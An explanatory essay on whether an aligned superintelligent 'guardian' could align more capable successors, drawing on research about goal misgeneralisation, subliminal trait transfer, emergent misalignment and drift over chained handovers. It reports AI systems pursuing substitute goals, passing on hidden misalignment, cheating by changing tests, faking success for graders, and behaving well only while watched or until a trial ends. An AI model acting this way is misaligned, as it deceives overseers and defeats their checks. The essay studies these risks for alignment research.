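The agent was still good at navigating and picking things up. In goal misgeneralisation, unlike ordinary failure, the system keeps its abilities in the new situation but appears to use them for another goal. Langosco and colleagues think this could be more dangerous than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause much worse results.

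Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. An agent that wants only to open chests and an agent that also wants keys will both collect 5 keys and open 5 chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the first agent will stop after 5 keys, while the second will keep collecting. Similarly, if a guardian's successor learned to protect people in situations where more computing power always helped, it might come to want computing power for its own sake, and nobody would notice until it had more than it needed.

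Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn the substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or brings more frequent success. In another of their games, the agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. To test whether it was heading for the wall there, they made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, which suggests it had learned to move right.

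### Why a perfect statement of the goal is not enough

Nobody had made a mistake in the scoring. The experimenters wanted the agent to open chests and rewarded it for opening chests. But training uses the score only to compare ways of behaving. Let π and π′ be two ways of behaving, and let J be the average score over the training situations. If π and π′ are the same in all of those situations, then

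J(π) = J(π′),

whatever the scoring rule is. A better rule can change which behaviour wins in training, but it cannot separate two goals that both lead to that behaviour.

A successor could understand a perfect written statement of the intended goal and still have a different goal.

It helps more to train the system in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. In a similar experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The trained agent found coins anywhere in the level, so the training did not have to cover every position. In the keys-and-chests game, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) treats mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests as hardly distinguishing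 the two goals, and mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests as mostly distinguishing them.

The designers could choose such mazes because they already had a particular wrong goal in mind. A guardian could think of far more wrong goals than its builders did and invent situations to expose each one. It would have the most trouble with goals that change the successor's behavior only when the successor really has power, because no safe training can include that situation.

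### What the guardian's existence proves

The builders of an aligned guardian trained a superintelligence that learned the goals they intended, but they may have succeeded without a method that will work on the successor. The guardian's alignment therefore doesn't prove that inner alignment is a solved problem, or that the guardian can use the same method again.

If the humans who aligned the guardian understood why their method worked, the guardian can use their explanation to work out which conditions the method needs and check whether a more capable successor would meet them. The successor might not, but the guardian would find this out before training began.

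The builders may instead have found a method that works only up to some level of capability. For example, a method might depend on catching bad behaviour during training, and stop working once the system can tell when anyone is checking. Such a method is dangerous to rely on because it will have worked on every system before the first one that defeats it. Or the builders may have been lucky, in which case their method is no more likely to work the next time.

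Invented figures show why one success is weak evidence about the next attempt. Suppose that, before the guardian existed, there was a 10 per cent chance that the method worked at every level, a 20 per cent chance that it worked only up to the guardian's level, and a 70 per cent chance that any success would be mostly luck. Suppose also that a working method succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and that an attempt that relies on luck, or on a method used above its limit, succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The builders' chance of success (P₁) was then about 36 per cent.

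After the builders succeed, the probability that they were merely lucky falls from 70 to 20 per cent. But a method with a limit is still twice as likely as one without, because success was equally likely with either. The guardian's chance of success with the same method is therefore about 33 per cent, slightly lower than its builders' was. To do better, it has to improve the method or find out which explanation is true.

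The guardian could test whether an aligned result was luck by repeating the training from different random starting weights. If luck would produce an aligned system only one time in ten, the chance of ten new systems all being aligned by luck would be one in ten billion. The guardian could also start with systems much weaker than itself, whose failures would be less dangerous and easier to recognise.

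The superintelligence would have to look closely at the results of training. In Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, eight models whose training differed only in the random seed all mentioned owls every time they chose an animal. Yet when asked to continue a list of numbers, one gave a purely numerical answer 96.5 per cent of the time and another only 1.5 per cent. Even if the systems agreed, they might not have the intended goals, since Langosco and colleagues' agents learned wrong goals consistently across several random seeds.

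It is harder to detect whether the method fails above some level of capability. The guardian could train increasingly capable systems and watch for a rising rate of failure, but if the limit is just above its own level, there might be no warning. If the guardian thinks it understands the method, it can test that understanding by predicting which changes to the training should make the method fail, then trying those changes on weak systems. Correct predictions would be better evidence than another successful training run.

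### Five ways to make a successor

The guardian need not repeat its own training. It has at least five ways to make a successor, and it could combine them.

| Method | What the successor gets from the guardian | Where unintended goals can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | The guardian's choice of examples and rewards | Any other goal that fits the training equally well |
| Further training of the guardian's weights | The guardian's goals, at least at first | Changes to those goals as the new training adds abilities |
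| Distillation, or training on the guardian's outputs | Whatever the outputs convey | Traits that the outputs convey without anyone noticing |
| Direct editing of the guardian's weights | Everything the edit leaves alone | Side effects, and edits that only hide a bad tendency |
| A newly designed architecture | Goals that the guardian can write down | Mistakes in writing them down, and any part that still has to be trained |

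Training from scratch is closest to what the human builders did. The guardian has better judgement than they had about examples and rewards, and it can control everything the successor reads. That control matters if a small amount of text about AI can change a model's choices as much as it did in Tice and colleagues' experiments. But the successor starts with no goals, so the guardian's own good goals give it no advantage.

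### Distillation and traits that pass unseen

Distillation makes use of the guardian's goals, because a student model learns to imitate a teacher model and the guardian can be the teacher. The guardian's builders had no aligned superintelligence for it to imitate.

A student can also pick up traits that do not appear in the teacher's outputs, an effect that Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. The experimenters tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, and train a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. In some cases, the copy then names cats as its favourite animal far more often than before. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu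 and colleagues, 2026) reports that students in the original experiments also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or written reasoning from a misaligned teacher.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot make the student less like the teacher by the measure on which the teacher was trained. A simplified calculation gives the idea. Let v be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights, and let the matrix J give the effect of small weight changes on the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jv. One training step of size η to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJv, and the overlap between this change and v is

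v · ηJᵀJv = η|Jv|².

The right-hand side is never negative. When the student learns to write the teacher's numbers, its weights also move slightly towards the teacher's, and so does its other behaviour. If the student and teacher had started from different weights, v would describe a change to a different network, and the calculation would not apply.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters, using small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted a success when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students were trained on numbers generated by a teacher with no added preference.

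| Teacher and student | Successful runs (%) | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

A teacher can pass a trait to a student that doesn't share its starting model, but sharing one makes a large difference when the student learns from lists of numbers. A shared starting model gave no consistent advantage when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each next word. With this method, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, though it picked up little from any of them in return. That is mildly encouraging for a guardian with a more capable student. *Verbalizing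 Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also notes that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network and leaves the original weights unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Directions they extracted from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists, which fits the idea that much of the signal is specific to one model.

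The student may also learn a different trait from the teacher's. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers generated by a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, the first group named cats in 42 per cent of answers and the second in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. The students had picked up the teacher's focus on cats, but mostly not its attitude to them. However, students of a teacher that hated crimson rarely chose it as their favourite colour. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher's trait can raise the probability of related traits in the student. A guardian that thinks constantly about attacks on humanity could therefore pass on its focus on attacks without its opposition to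 them.

Tests of behaviour may miss traits that training has passed on. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls along a chain of ten models, then removed the system prompt, the standing instruction used throughout training. The last models never mentioned an owl in 180 answers, although their activations were still shifted in the owl direction for every question. When the researchers added that shift to the original model's activations, it mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers without the system prompt. A guardian can also look for such traces in the weights. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student model's trait by working out which words its weight changes favoured.

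Askin and colleagues studied misalignment, a trait that matters more than a favourite animal. They made teacher models misaligned by training them on bad medical or sports advice, then used these teachers to train copies of the original Llama model, the students, on harmless material. In the tests, the misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 83 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the original model. The table gives the students' rates.

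| What the student learned from | Harmless questions on many subjects (%) | Maths problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 58 | 26 |
| Its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67 | 25 |
| The teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 72 | 32 |

A filter had removed misaligned answers from the teacher's writing. The students in the middle row were not trained on anything the teacher wrote, so inspecting its writing would not have protected them. Askin and colleagues conclude that safe distillation depends on the teacher's alignment as well as on the data.

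This also helps the guardian. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students an aligned teacher, all three methods brought the students back close to the original model's level. Good behaviour passed on more completely than bad behaviour had. The researchers suggest that this is because the models had received extensive safety training before they were misaligned. If so, the aligned teacher may only have restored the effects of that earlier training, which a successor trained from scratch would not have.

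An aligned teacher probably helps most when the successor starts from the guardian's own weights, but that is also when hidden flaws would pass on most easily.

### Further training and emergent misalignment

Further training of the guardian's own weights starts from the right goals, but training for some narrow ability may change them.

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that this can happen, and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time to eight selected questions, and 6 per cent of the time to 48 questions chosen in advance. When they presented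 the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant writes insecure code, as well as how to write it. Nadaf found evidence for this by telling a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that a speaker was reckless or cautious, and recording how its activations changed over identical text. The pattern of changes was similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before the harmful training. Blocking the pattern throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference.

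In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, and they reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. The correlation between a question's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as code instead of advice, reduced the effect by 52.5 per cent on average. This account is more hopeful for a guardian than the persona account, because the guardian could estimate before training which of the successor's other behaviours were likely to change.

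A guardian might reward bad behaviour by accident, even though it would not deliberately train its successor on bad advice. For example, the successor might cheat on a hard programming task without the score revealing it. Li and colleagues list this kind of cheating among the causes of emergent misalignment that other researchers have found. Deleting the examples of cheating may not be enough, since Askin and colleagues cite a case in which a company's model remained misaligned after the researchers deleted them.

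The known remedies have problems. Changing the stated purpose of the training worked for Betley and colleagues, but not in Nadaf's smaller test. There, models trained on the "educational" code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on plain insecure code (4.5 to 8.0 per cent, against 1.8 to 5.2). Blocking the pattern in the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That was harmless when the behaviour was bad advice, but a guardian would be training its successor to do something useful, and blocking might stop the successor from learning it.

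Askin and colleagues had more success with further training on good examples. In most cases it reduced misaligned answers almost to zero, even when the good examples came from a different task than the bad ones. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are sceptical about such recoveries because rapid realignment largely disappeared in their experiments once they controlled for response length. A low overall rate of misaligned answers can also mislead, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways.

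These experiments used models far weaker than a guardian, and some of the effects were small. The results are still evidence against the assumption that a system with good goals will keep those goals while it learns something else.

### Editing the weights or starting from a new design

Direct editing would avoid this risk if the guardian could improve its abilities without changing its goals. The closest experiments test the opposite, which is removing a bad tendency without changing abilities. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a model's weights after training, and none of them removed it. After the most precise edit, the misalignment came back as easily as before, and about 97 per cent of the pattern had re-formed in the part of the activations that the edit had cleared.

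With a new architecture, the guardian might not need to convey goals through training examples. It could design a system with an explicit list of goals and a separate part that plans how to achieve them. Outer alignment would remain a problem, and the guardian would still have to connect words such as "harm" to what they refer to in the world. If it trained a network to recognise harm, that network could learn a substitute, just as the maze agent did.

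A new design also loses some of the benefit of similarity. The results for Pythia and OLMo suggest that hidden traits pass less easily between models with different architectures. This protects the successor from some of the guardian's unknown flaws, but it may also keep out good traits that the guardian cannot describe.

### How far instruction-following generalises

The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that ordinary training may work better than all this suggests. Language models that learn to follow instructions on a narrow range of tasks, such as answering questions in English, go on to follow them in other languages and in programming. The essay explains that a model already has the concept of following instructions from reading human text, so training only has to bring it out.

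Unlike the maze agent, which started out knowing nothing about what its designers wanted, the guardian's successor would presumably have an excellent concept of what the guardian wants. It would also have an excellent concept of what the guardian will reward, and in most of its training, pursuing either would lead to the same behaviour.

The essay also draws an analogy with evolution, which "trained" people to reproduce. Most people still want children, usually their own, even though the world is very different from the one in which humans evolved. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy to argue the opposite, because people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. Both observations are true. They suggest that a learned goal can survive a great change in circumstances but still differ slightly from the goal that training rewarded, and even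 a slight difference might be too much in a guardian's successor.

According to the essay, if alignment is easy for humans, it may be easy for AIs too. They could use the same method, training the successor on difficult instructions and relying on it to behave the same way when it has more power. The predecessor could score work it could not do itself, such as forecasts of past events whose outcomes it had hidden from the successor. This would reliably measure ability, but the maze agent's designers also had a reliable score, and training on it did not give the agent the right goal.

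Commenters on the essay doubt that the recipe is as good as it looks. One recalls a simulated robot hand that learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people grading it could not tell the difference. This commenter expects AIs to learn to write alignment plans that merely look good in the same way, and also argues that training an AI to pursue goals better makes it less willing to accept correction. Another says that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. People can often catch this by checking whether it changed the tests, but there is no such simple check on whether a change to an AI will make it more obedient.

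The author replies that the predecessor never has to rely on good behaviour carrying over to a completely new situation. It gives the successor only work slightly harder than what the successor was trained on, and AIs can take on more of the checking as they produce more work that needs it. If the guardian's successor is only a little more capable than the guardian, the recipe probably has a good chance of working again. Salib's argument that an AI faces the same inner alignment problem as its builders is strongest when the successor has to be much more capable than the guardian and the guardian can't explain why its own training succeeded.

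## Small steps and many handovers

A guardian that can align only a slightly more capable successor might still reach a far more capable system, because the successor can build a successor of its own. This chain argument has the form of a proof by induction.

1. The first system is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy system can build a slightly more capable one that is also trustworthy.
3. Therefore every system in the chain is trustworthy, however capable the last one is.

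In *Chaining God* (2007), Stuart Armstrong proposed such a chain to keep a superhuman AI under human control. People may never understand the most advanced AI well enough to trust it, but they can understand the first one, which checks the second, and so on. Armstrong describes his approach as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

In the wiki entry *AGI Chaining*, TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair describe the proposal's rules and costs. If anyone reports that an AI in the chain is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start again from the beginning. Each AI may improve on the previous one only as far as the previous one can still understand it, which makes the method slow. They write that "we're probably doomed" if the chain breaks and nobody notices.

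### Testing the two premises

The first premise holds for a guardian by assumption, but making it true was the whole problem for the guardian's builders. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* defends the second premise. The essay, a September 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that no system in the chain has to align one vastly smarter than itself, so the task need not get much harder with each handover.

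A commenter asked how people would oversee AIs that do alignment research. In reply, the author imagined superintelligences building Dyson spheres, huge structures that collect a star's energy. People could not supervise that work, but a slightly weaker superintelligence could, and an even weaker one would have trained that supervisor. On this view, people need to align only the first system, which does not have to be much smarter than they are.

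The essay adds that the first system could be only partly trustworthy. Suppose people can trust an AI with research projects that would take an expert 12 months. They ask it to build an AI that they can trust with 24-month projects, and many copies of the first AI together judge the second one's work. Later AIs in the chain might be trustworthy in leadership or diplomacy. But the plan works only if building a trustworthy 24-month AI takes at most 12 months of expert work. If it takes 30 months, the first AI can't be trusted to do it. A guardian could also reach a level at which it can't align even a slightly stronger system.

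The essay addresses the objection that small steps merely spread one enormous change over many stages. It argues that AIs can do more of the checking as they become more capable.

This is a good reply if the problem is too little checking, but it doesn't help if the checkers make the same mistake every time. Some changes also can't be divided into small ones. Somewhere in the chain, a small gain in ability makes a system able to defeat everyone who might stop it. The essay answers that an AI could seize power only by disobeying instructions on a research task much like those in its training, so fairly reliable obedience should be enough. That is plausible for an AI that does research, but a guardian's successor takes over protecting humanity. The guardian knows from its own case how one system behaves with that much power, but the successor may be the first system able to defeat the guardian.

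Experiments have given mixed results on whether small steps help. Burns and colleagues had a small model teach a somewhat larger one to solve chess puzzles, and that model then taught a still larger one. Accuracy kept rising with the intermediate models, but without them the gains levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew. The researchers still doubted that this simple method would be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

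*Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the reverse with a method in which the student learns from a teacher's judgements of the student's own answers. Every chain's peak score was slightly below the score from direct teaching by the smallest model (76.8 against 77.7 per cent for the largest student), and longer chains ended slightly lower than shorter ones. The paper suggests this is because a higher-scoring teacher helps only if it has new abilities to pass on.

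Both experiments measured ability at a task. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) came closer to testing trustworthiness by measuring how much a strong model deceived its weak supervisor. Putting an intermediate model between the two consistently reduced the deception, but only to some extent. The reduction may have occurred because the intermediate model had knowledge that the weak one lacked.

### A small risk repeated

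Even if the second premise is very nearly true, a long chain can fail. If each handover fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n handovers all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each handover has a 1 per cent chance of failing, 100 handovers all succeed about 37 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance that all 100 succeed, the guardian and its successors need a failure rate of about 0.1 per cent per handover.

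Handovers can carry a larger total risk than the human builders' task even if each one is far easier, because the builders had to succeed only once and handovers are repeated. Suppose the builders' chance of success (P₁) was 30 per cent and the chance for each handover (P₂) is 99 per cent. The chance that 120 handovers all succeed is then just below 30 per cent.

The prospects improve greatly if each generation is better at handovers than the last. If the failure rate starts at 1 per cent and halves every time, the whole chain succeeds about 98 per cent of the time, however long it is. A slower improvement may not be enough. Suppose the rate is 1 per cent for the first handover, half of 1 per cent for the second, a third of 1 per cent for the third, and so on. The chance of success is 95 per cent after 100 handovers and 87 per cent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero as the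 chain gets longer. An endless chain has a chance of lasting only if its failure rates add up to a finite number.

Failures may also have a common cause, which can make the total risk smaller. Suppose the guardian's method is equally likely to never fail or to fail in 2 per cent of handovers. The first handover still has a 1 per cent risk, but the chance that 100 handovers all succeed is now about 57 per cent. Early successes also make it more likely that the method is the reliable one, though they are much weaker evidence if the method might stop working above some level of capability.

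The guardian can partly choose how many handovers to make. Suppose one large step would fail 40 per cent of the time. If the risk is proportional to the size of the step, ten equal smaller steps have a 4 per cent risk each and a 34 per cent chance of at least one failure, which is hardly an improvement. If the risk is proportional to the square of the step's size, the ten steps have a 0.4 per cent risk each and only a 4 per cent chance of at least one failure.

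However, a handover probably carries some risk whatever its size, for example from a mistake in transferring power. If this adds 0.5 per cent to the risk of every step in the second case, the guardian does best with about nine steps, which together have about a 9 per cent chance of failure. With a hundred steps, the chance would be about 40 per cent, the same as for the single jump. The chain argument therefore works only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step and the guardian avoids making the steps too small. It is not enough for a small step to be safer than a large one.

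### Errors that shrink or grow

A handover can also succeed on the whole and still shift the goals a little. Let dₙ be the distance between the goals of the nth system and the goals that would be good for humanity. A simple model of the next system's error is

dₙ₊₁ = a·dₙ + e,

where a is the share of the old error that survives a handover and e is the new error that the handover adds. The table shows what happens if the first system has no error and e is 1.

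| a | Error after 20 handovers | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | Settles at 10 |
| 1 | 20 | Grows by 1 each time |
| 1.1 | 57.3 | Grows faster and faster |

If each handover multiplies the inherited error by a and adds a new error e, the total error levels off at e/(1 − a) when a is below 1. When a is 1 or more, the total keeps growing, so even a tiny e eventually produces a large error.

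A guardian that passes on fixed values has an a of about 1, because it doesn't see its own errors as errors. Hao and Ho's specially trained models showed a similar tendency, favouring their own arbitrarily assigned accounts of "I" in a successor's training material.

A corrigible agent would have an a below 1, because it would try to correct its own misunderstandings of what its overseer wants. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano compares an AI that must preserve its values exactly to someone walking along a balance beam, where any slip means a fall, and a corrigible AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes lead back to the path. If he is right, the agent will correct small errors, and people need to worry only about an error large enough to destroy corrigibility. That would justify the assumption, used in the arithmetic of repeated risk, that each handover either succeeds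 or fails.

Christiano admits that some small changes to a mind would still be disastrous, and that designers have to make those changes unlikely. He also warns that if a system defers to people only because deferring serves the long-term values it shares with them, even a slight difference in values would make the system and its overseers adversaries.

### The basin of good deference

Willingness to accept correction is not enough if an AI is bad at aligning its successors. Redwood Research therefore describes a wider condition, the basin of good deference. An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make later AIs better in all three respects, without any of them taking over or causing a catastrophe.

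To be inside the basin, an AI must not scheme and must remain open to correction by some group of people or a process that people run. It also has to do good work on vague questions where nobody can check its answers, anticipate safety problems, and decide sensibly when to build something stronger. These qualities have to improve with each generation, probably by more than ordinary capabilities work would improve them. The first AI doesn't need all of them. If people can safely rely on it for everything except strategy, they can make the strategic decisions themselves until a later AI can take over.

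The drift model can represent a basin if a depends on the size of the error. A system with badly mistaken goals or poor judgement will probably also do a bad job of correcting its successor. An invented example is

dₙ₊₁ = 0.5dₙ + 0.05dₙ² + e.

If e is 1, a chain that starts with an error below about 7.2 settles at an error of about 2.8, and a chain that starts above 7.2 gets worse without limit. If e rises to 1.3, there is no basin, so even a chain that starts with no error eventually gets worse without limit, although at first it looks much like a chain that settles.

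Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how the basin works and how easily an AI could get into it. If there is no basin, people could rely on AIs for other work but not for making the next AIs more reliable. Redwood Research thinks it is more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach than that there is no basin.

An aligned guardian starts with a small error, which helps, but it could still have poor judgement about minds stronger than its own. The size of e also matters and probably depends on the size of each step. Inside a basin, small steps have a clear advantage if each handover includes the same amount of correction, because e is smaller and the total error no longer grows with the number of handovers. This advantage applies only to gradual errors, since the total risk of a sudden failure still grows with each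 handover.

### Faults that nobody sees

Correction works only on errors that someone can detect. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that repeated testing and repair would quickly remove an AI's visible faults and then stop helping, leaving the most important faults in place.

The essay compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. Lake tests will soon help them fix the leaks and the drag, but after that they will learn little more from the lake and will need a theory of what waves, salt and age do to a hull. For an AI, the storm might come after it has run ten large research projects, improved itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Nobody has a good theory of how that affects its goals. Training against a visible fault can make matters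 worse, because it may hide the fault without removing the cause.

A small change to the drift model shows how serious this could be. Suppose each handover adds one unit of new error, 0.9 visible and 0.1 hidden, and halves the existing visible error but cannot reduce the hidden error. The visible error settles at 1.8. The hidden error is only 2 after 20 handovers, but it reaches 10 after 100 and keeps growing. Anyone who measured only the visible error would believe the chain was inside a basin.

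Asking the AI to look for its own hidden faults may not solve this. The essay predicts that an AI will be in much the same position as its developers, guessing how it will change in circumstances it has never faced. It concludes that the approach is almost certain to fail, though this depends on the writer's rough estimate of how many undetectable faults are possible. Repairing visible faults would still improve the odds a little, according to the essay.

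The objection is weaker against a guardian than against AIs near the human level. According to the essay, an AI could avoid the problem by inventing a way to build minds that engineers can understand and predict. Human-level AIs might have to build something stronger before they managed that, but a superintelligence with no deadline could spend centuries on it before the first handover.

### Experiments with repeated self-improvement

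Current models can drift a long way when nothing corrects them. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained models repeatedly on their own behaviour. They gave a model 20 harmful requests, all of which it refused or answered safely, and added a harmless phrase such as "Excellent". They then trained the model to respond without the phrase as it would have responded with it. The updated model became the teacher for the next round.

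In the version with the largest effect, compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31 to 97 per cent for a Qwen model and from 26 to 94 per cent for a Phi model. When the added phrase was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell or stayed about the same. The effect also appeared when a simulated user praised the refusals, and it was stronger in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, the largest tested. Harmless training requests chosen at random did not cause it, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found other harmless requests that did.

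They suspect that the phrase slightly changes the first few words of an answer and that each round amplifies the change. This would make the drift worse than a series of random errors. A hundred errors of size 1 in random directions typically add up to about 10, because many cancel, but a hundred in the same direction add up to 100.

The published rates come from the round in which each model scored worst for safety, excluding rounds in which it produced mostly nonsense. The training also had no step to detect and repair a loss of safety. A guardian would test each version and could go back to an earlier one, so the experiment is better evidence that e can be large than that a must be above 1.

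Safety can also decline when the weights stay fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let seven models keep notes on how they had completed harmless tasks and consult those notes later. All seven then carried out harmful tasks more often. On one test of web use, the rate rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Adding other text of the same length to the instructions had little effect, so the cause seems to be the content of the notes, which recorded how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them.

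In the main runs, safety fell but soon levelled off, as the drift model predicts when a is below 1, and no model recovered. But Zhao and colleagues saw further decline in runs of more than 800 steps, so safety may still have been falling slowly in the main runs. Notes about refusals reduced the harmful behaviour but made the models refuse harmless tasks too.

*SEABench* (2026) compared agents that had modified themselves with agents that had not, in situations designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The modified agents failed on safety in 32 per cent of 3,435 attempts, and the unmodified ones in 24 per cent. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) likewise found that training on self-generated data could weaken safety even when the data contained nothing harmful. It proposes a short round of safety training afterwards, which corresponds to lowering *a* in the drift model.

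Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *SAHOO*. They had a model with 8 billion parameters revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles while a monitor measured how far each answer had moved from the first one. Average scores on this "Goal Drift Index" were between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three kinds of task, below the warning threshold of 0.44. Answers to coding and mathematics problems improved by 18.3 and 16.8 per cent without breaking any rules. Truthfulness improved by only 3.8 per cent, with 170 rule violations, more than half of them fabrications.

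This is weak evidence that monitoring keeps goals stable. The process stopped whenever the index passed the threshold, which partly kept scores low by design, and Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the monitor. The index covers meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical patterns, all of which can change when an answer improves. The cycles revised prompts and answers but did not change the model's weights. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled before the limit (27.5 and 91.5 per cent).

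Human developers have had mixed results in making new models safer than the ones they replace. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from four families. Attempts to provoke harmful answers succeeded more often against the newer models from GPT (by 8 per cent) and Claude (10 per cent), and less often against those from Pixtral (7 per cent) and Qwen (5 per cent). Each comparison covers only one change of generation.

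None of these studies follows a long series of handovers in which each system deliberately aligns a more capable one. In their survey, Pu and colleagues list self-improvement experiments with 15 self-edits, two training cycles, 20 or 40 rounds of experience, and 100 search steps. These units are not comparable, and Pu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether alignment survives longer sequences. Even if 100 real handovers all succeeded, that would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 per cent.

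### Competition over a very long chain

Some people doubt that any chain of AIs could preserve human goals for long enough. From our fish ancestors onward, each generation was slightly smarter than its parents and cared about much the same things, but people now care about religion and national prestige. AIs could change more, since biology does not constrain them. Even if each AI still cared a little about people, competition among AIs could make their society as a whole act as if none of them did.

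The analogy is weaker for a guardian without rivals. Evolution favoured the fish that left the most descendants, and no fish could reject its offspring for having the wrong goals. Competing AIs would be under similar pressure, because those that put less effort into preserving their goals could put more into growing. A lone guardian can reject a successor whose goals have shifted, and no competitor gains from the delay.

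The guardian's own work could still involve some competition. If the guardian trains a thousand candidates and keeps the most capable, it favours whatever makes a candidate score well, including a willingness to cheat. Checking the candidates' goals before comparing their abilities would reduce this pressure, but it would also favour candidates that are good at passing checks.

A guardian could catch gradual change by comparing each new system with the first one as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose its checks miss any change smaller than 1. A hundred successive changes of 0.9 would all pass a comparison with the predecessor and could add up to 90, while a comparison with the first system should reveal the drift by the second handover. But the first system would be much less capable than the hundredth, so it might misunderstand what it was judging, and the chain was supposed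 to avoid such large gaps in capability.

Armstrong's rule of starting again also works only while someone can still stop the latest system. The guardian could keep that power for a trial period, but a successor that recognised the trial might behave well only until it ended.

The number of handovers may matter more than any of these precautions. If 30 handovers were enough to deal with every danger facing humanity, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent per handover would give the chain a 97 per cent chance of success. The last system could then stop, as it would have no reason to keep upgrading even if it could continue for a million years.
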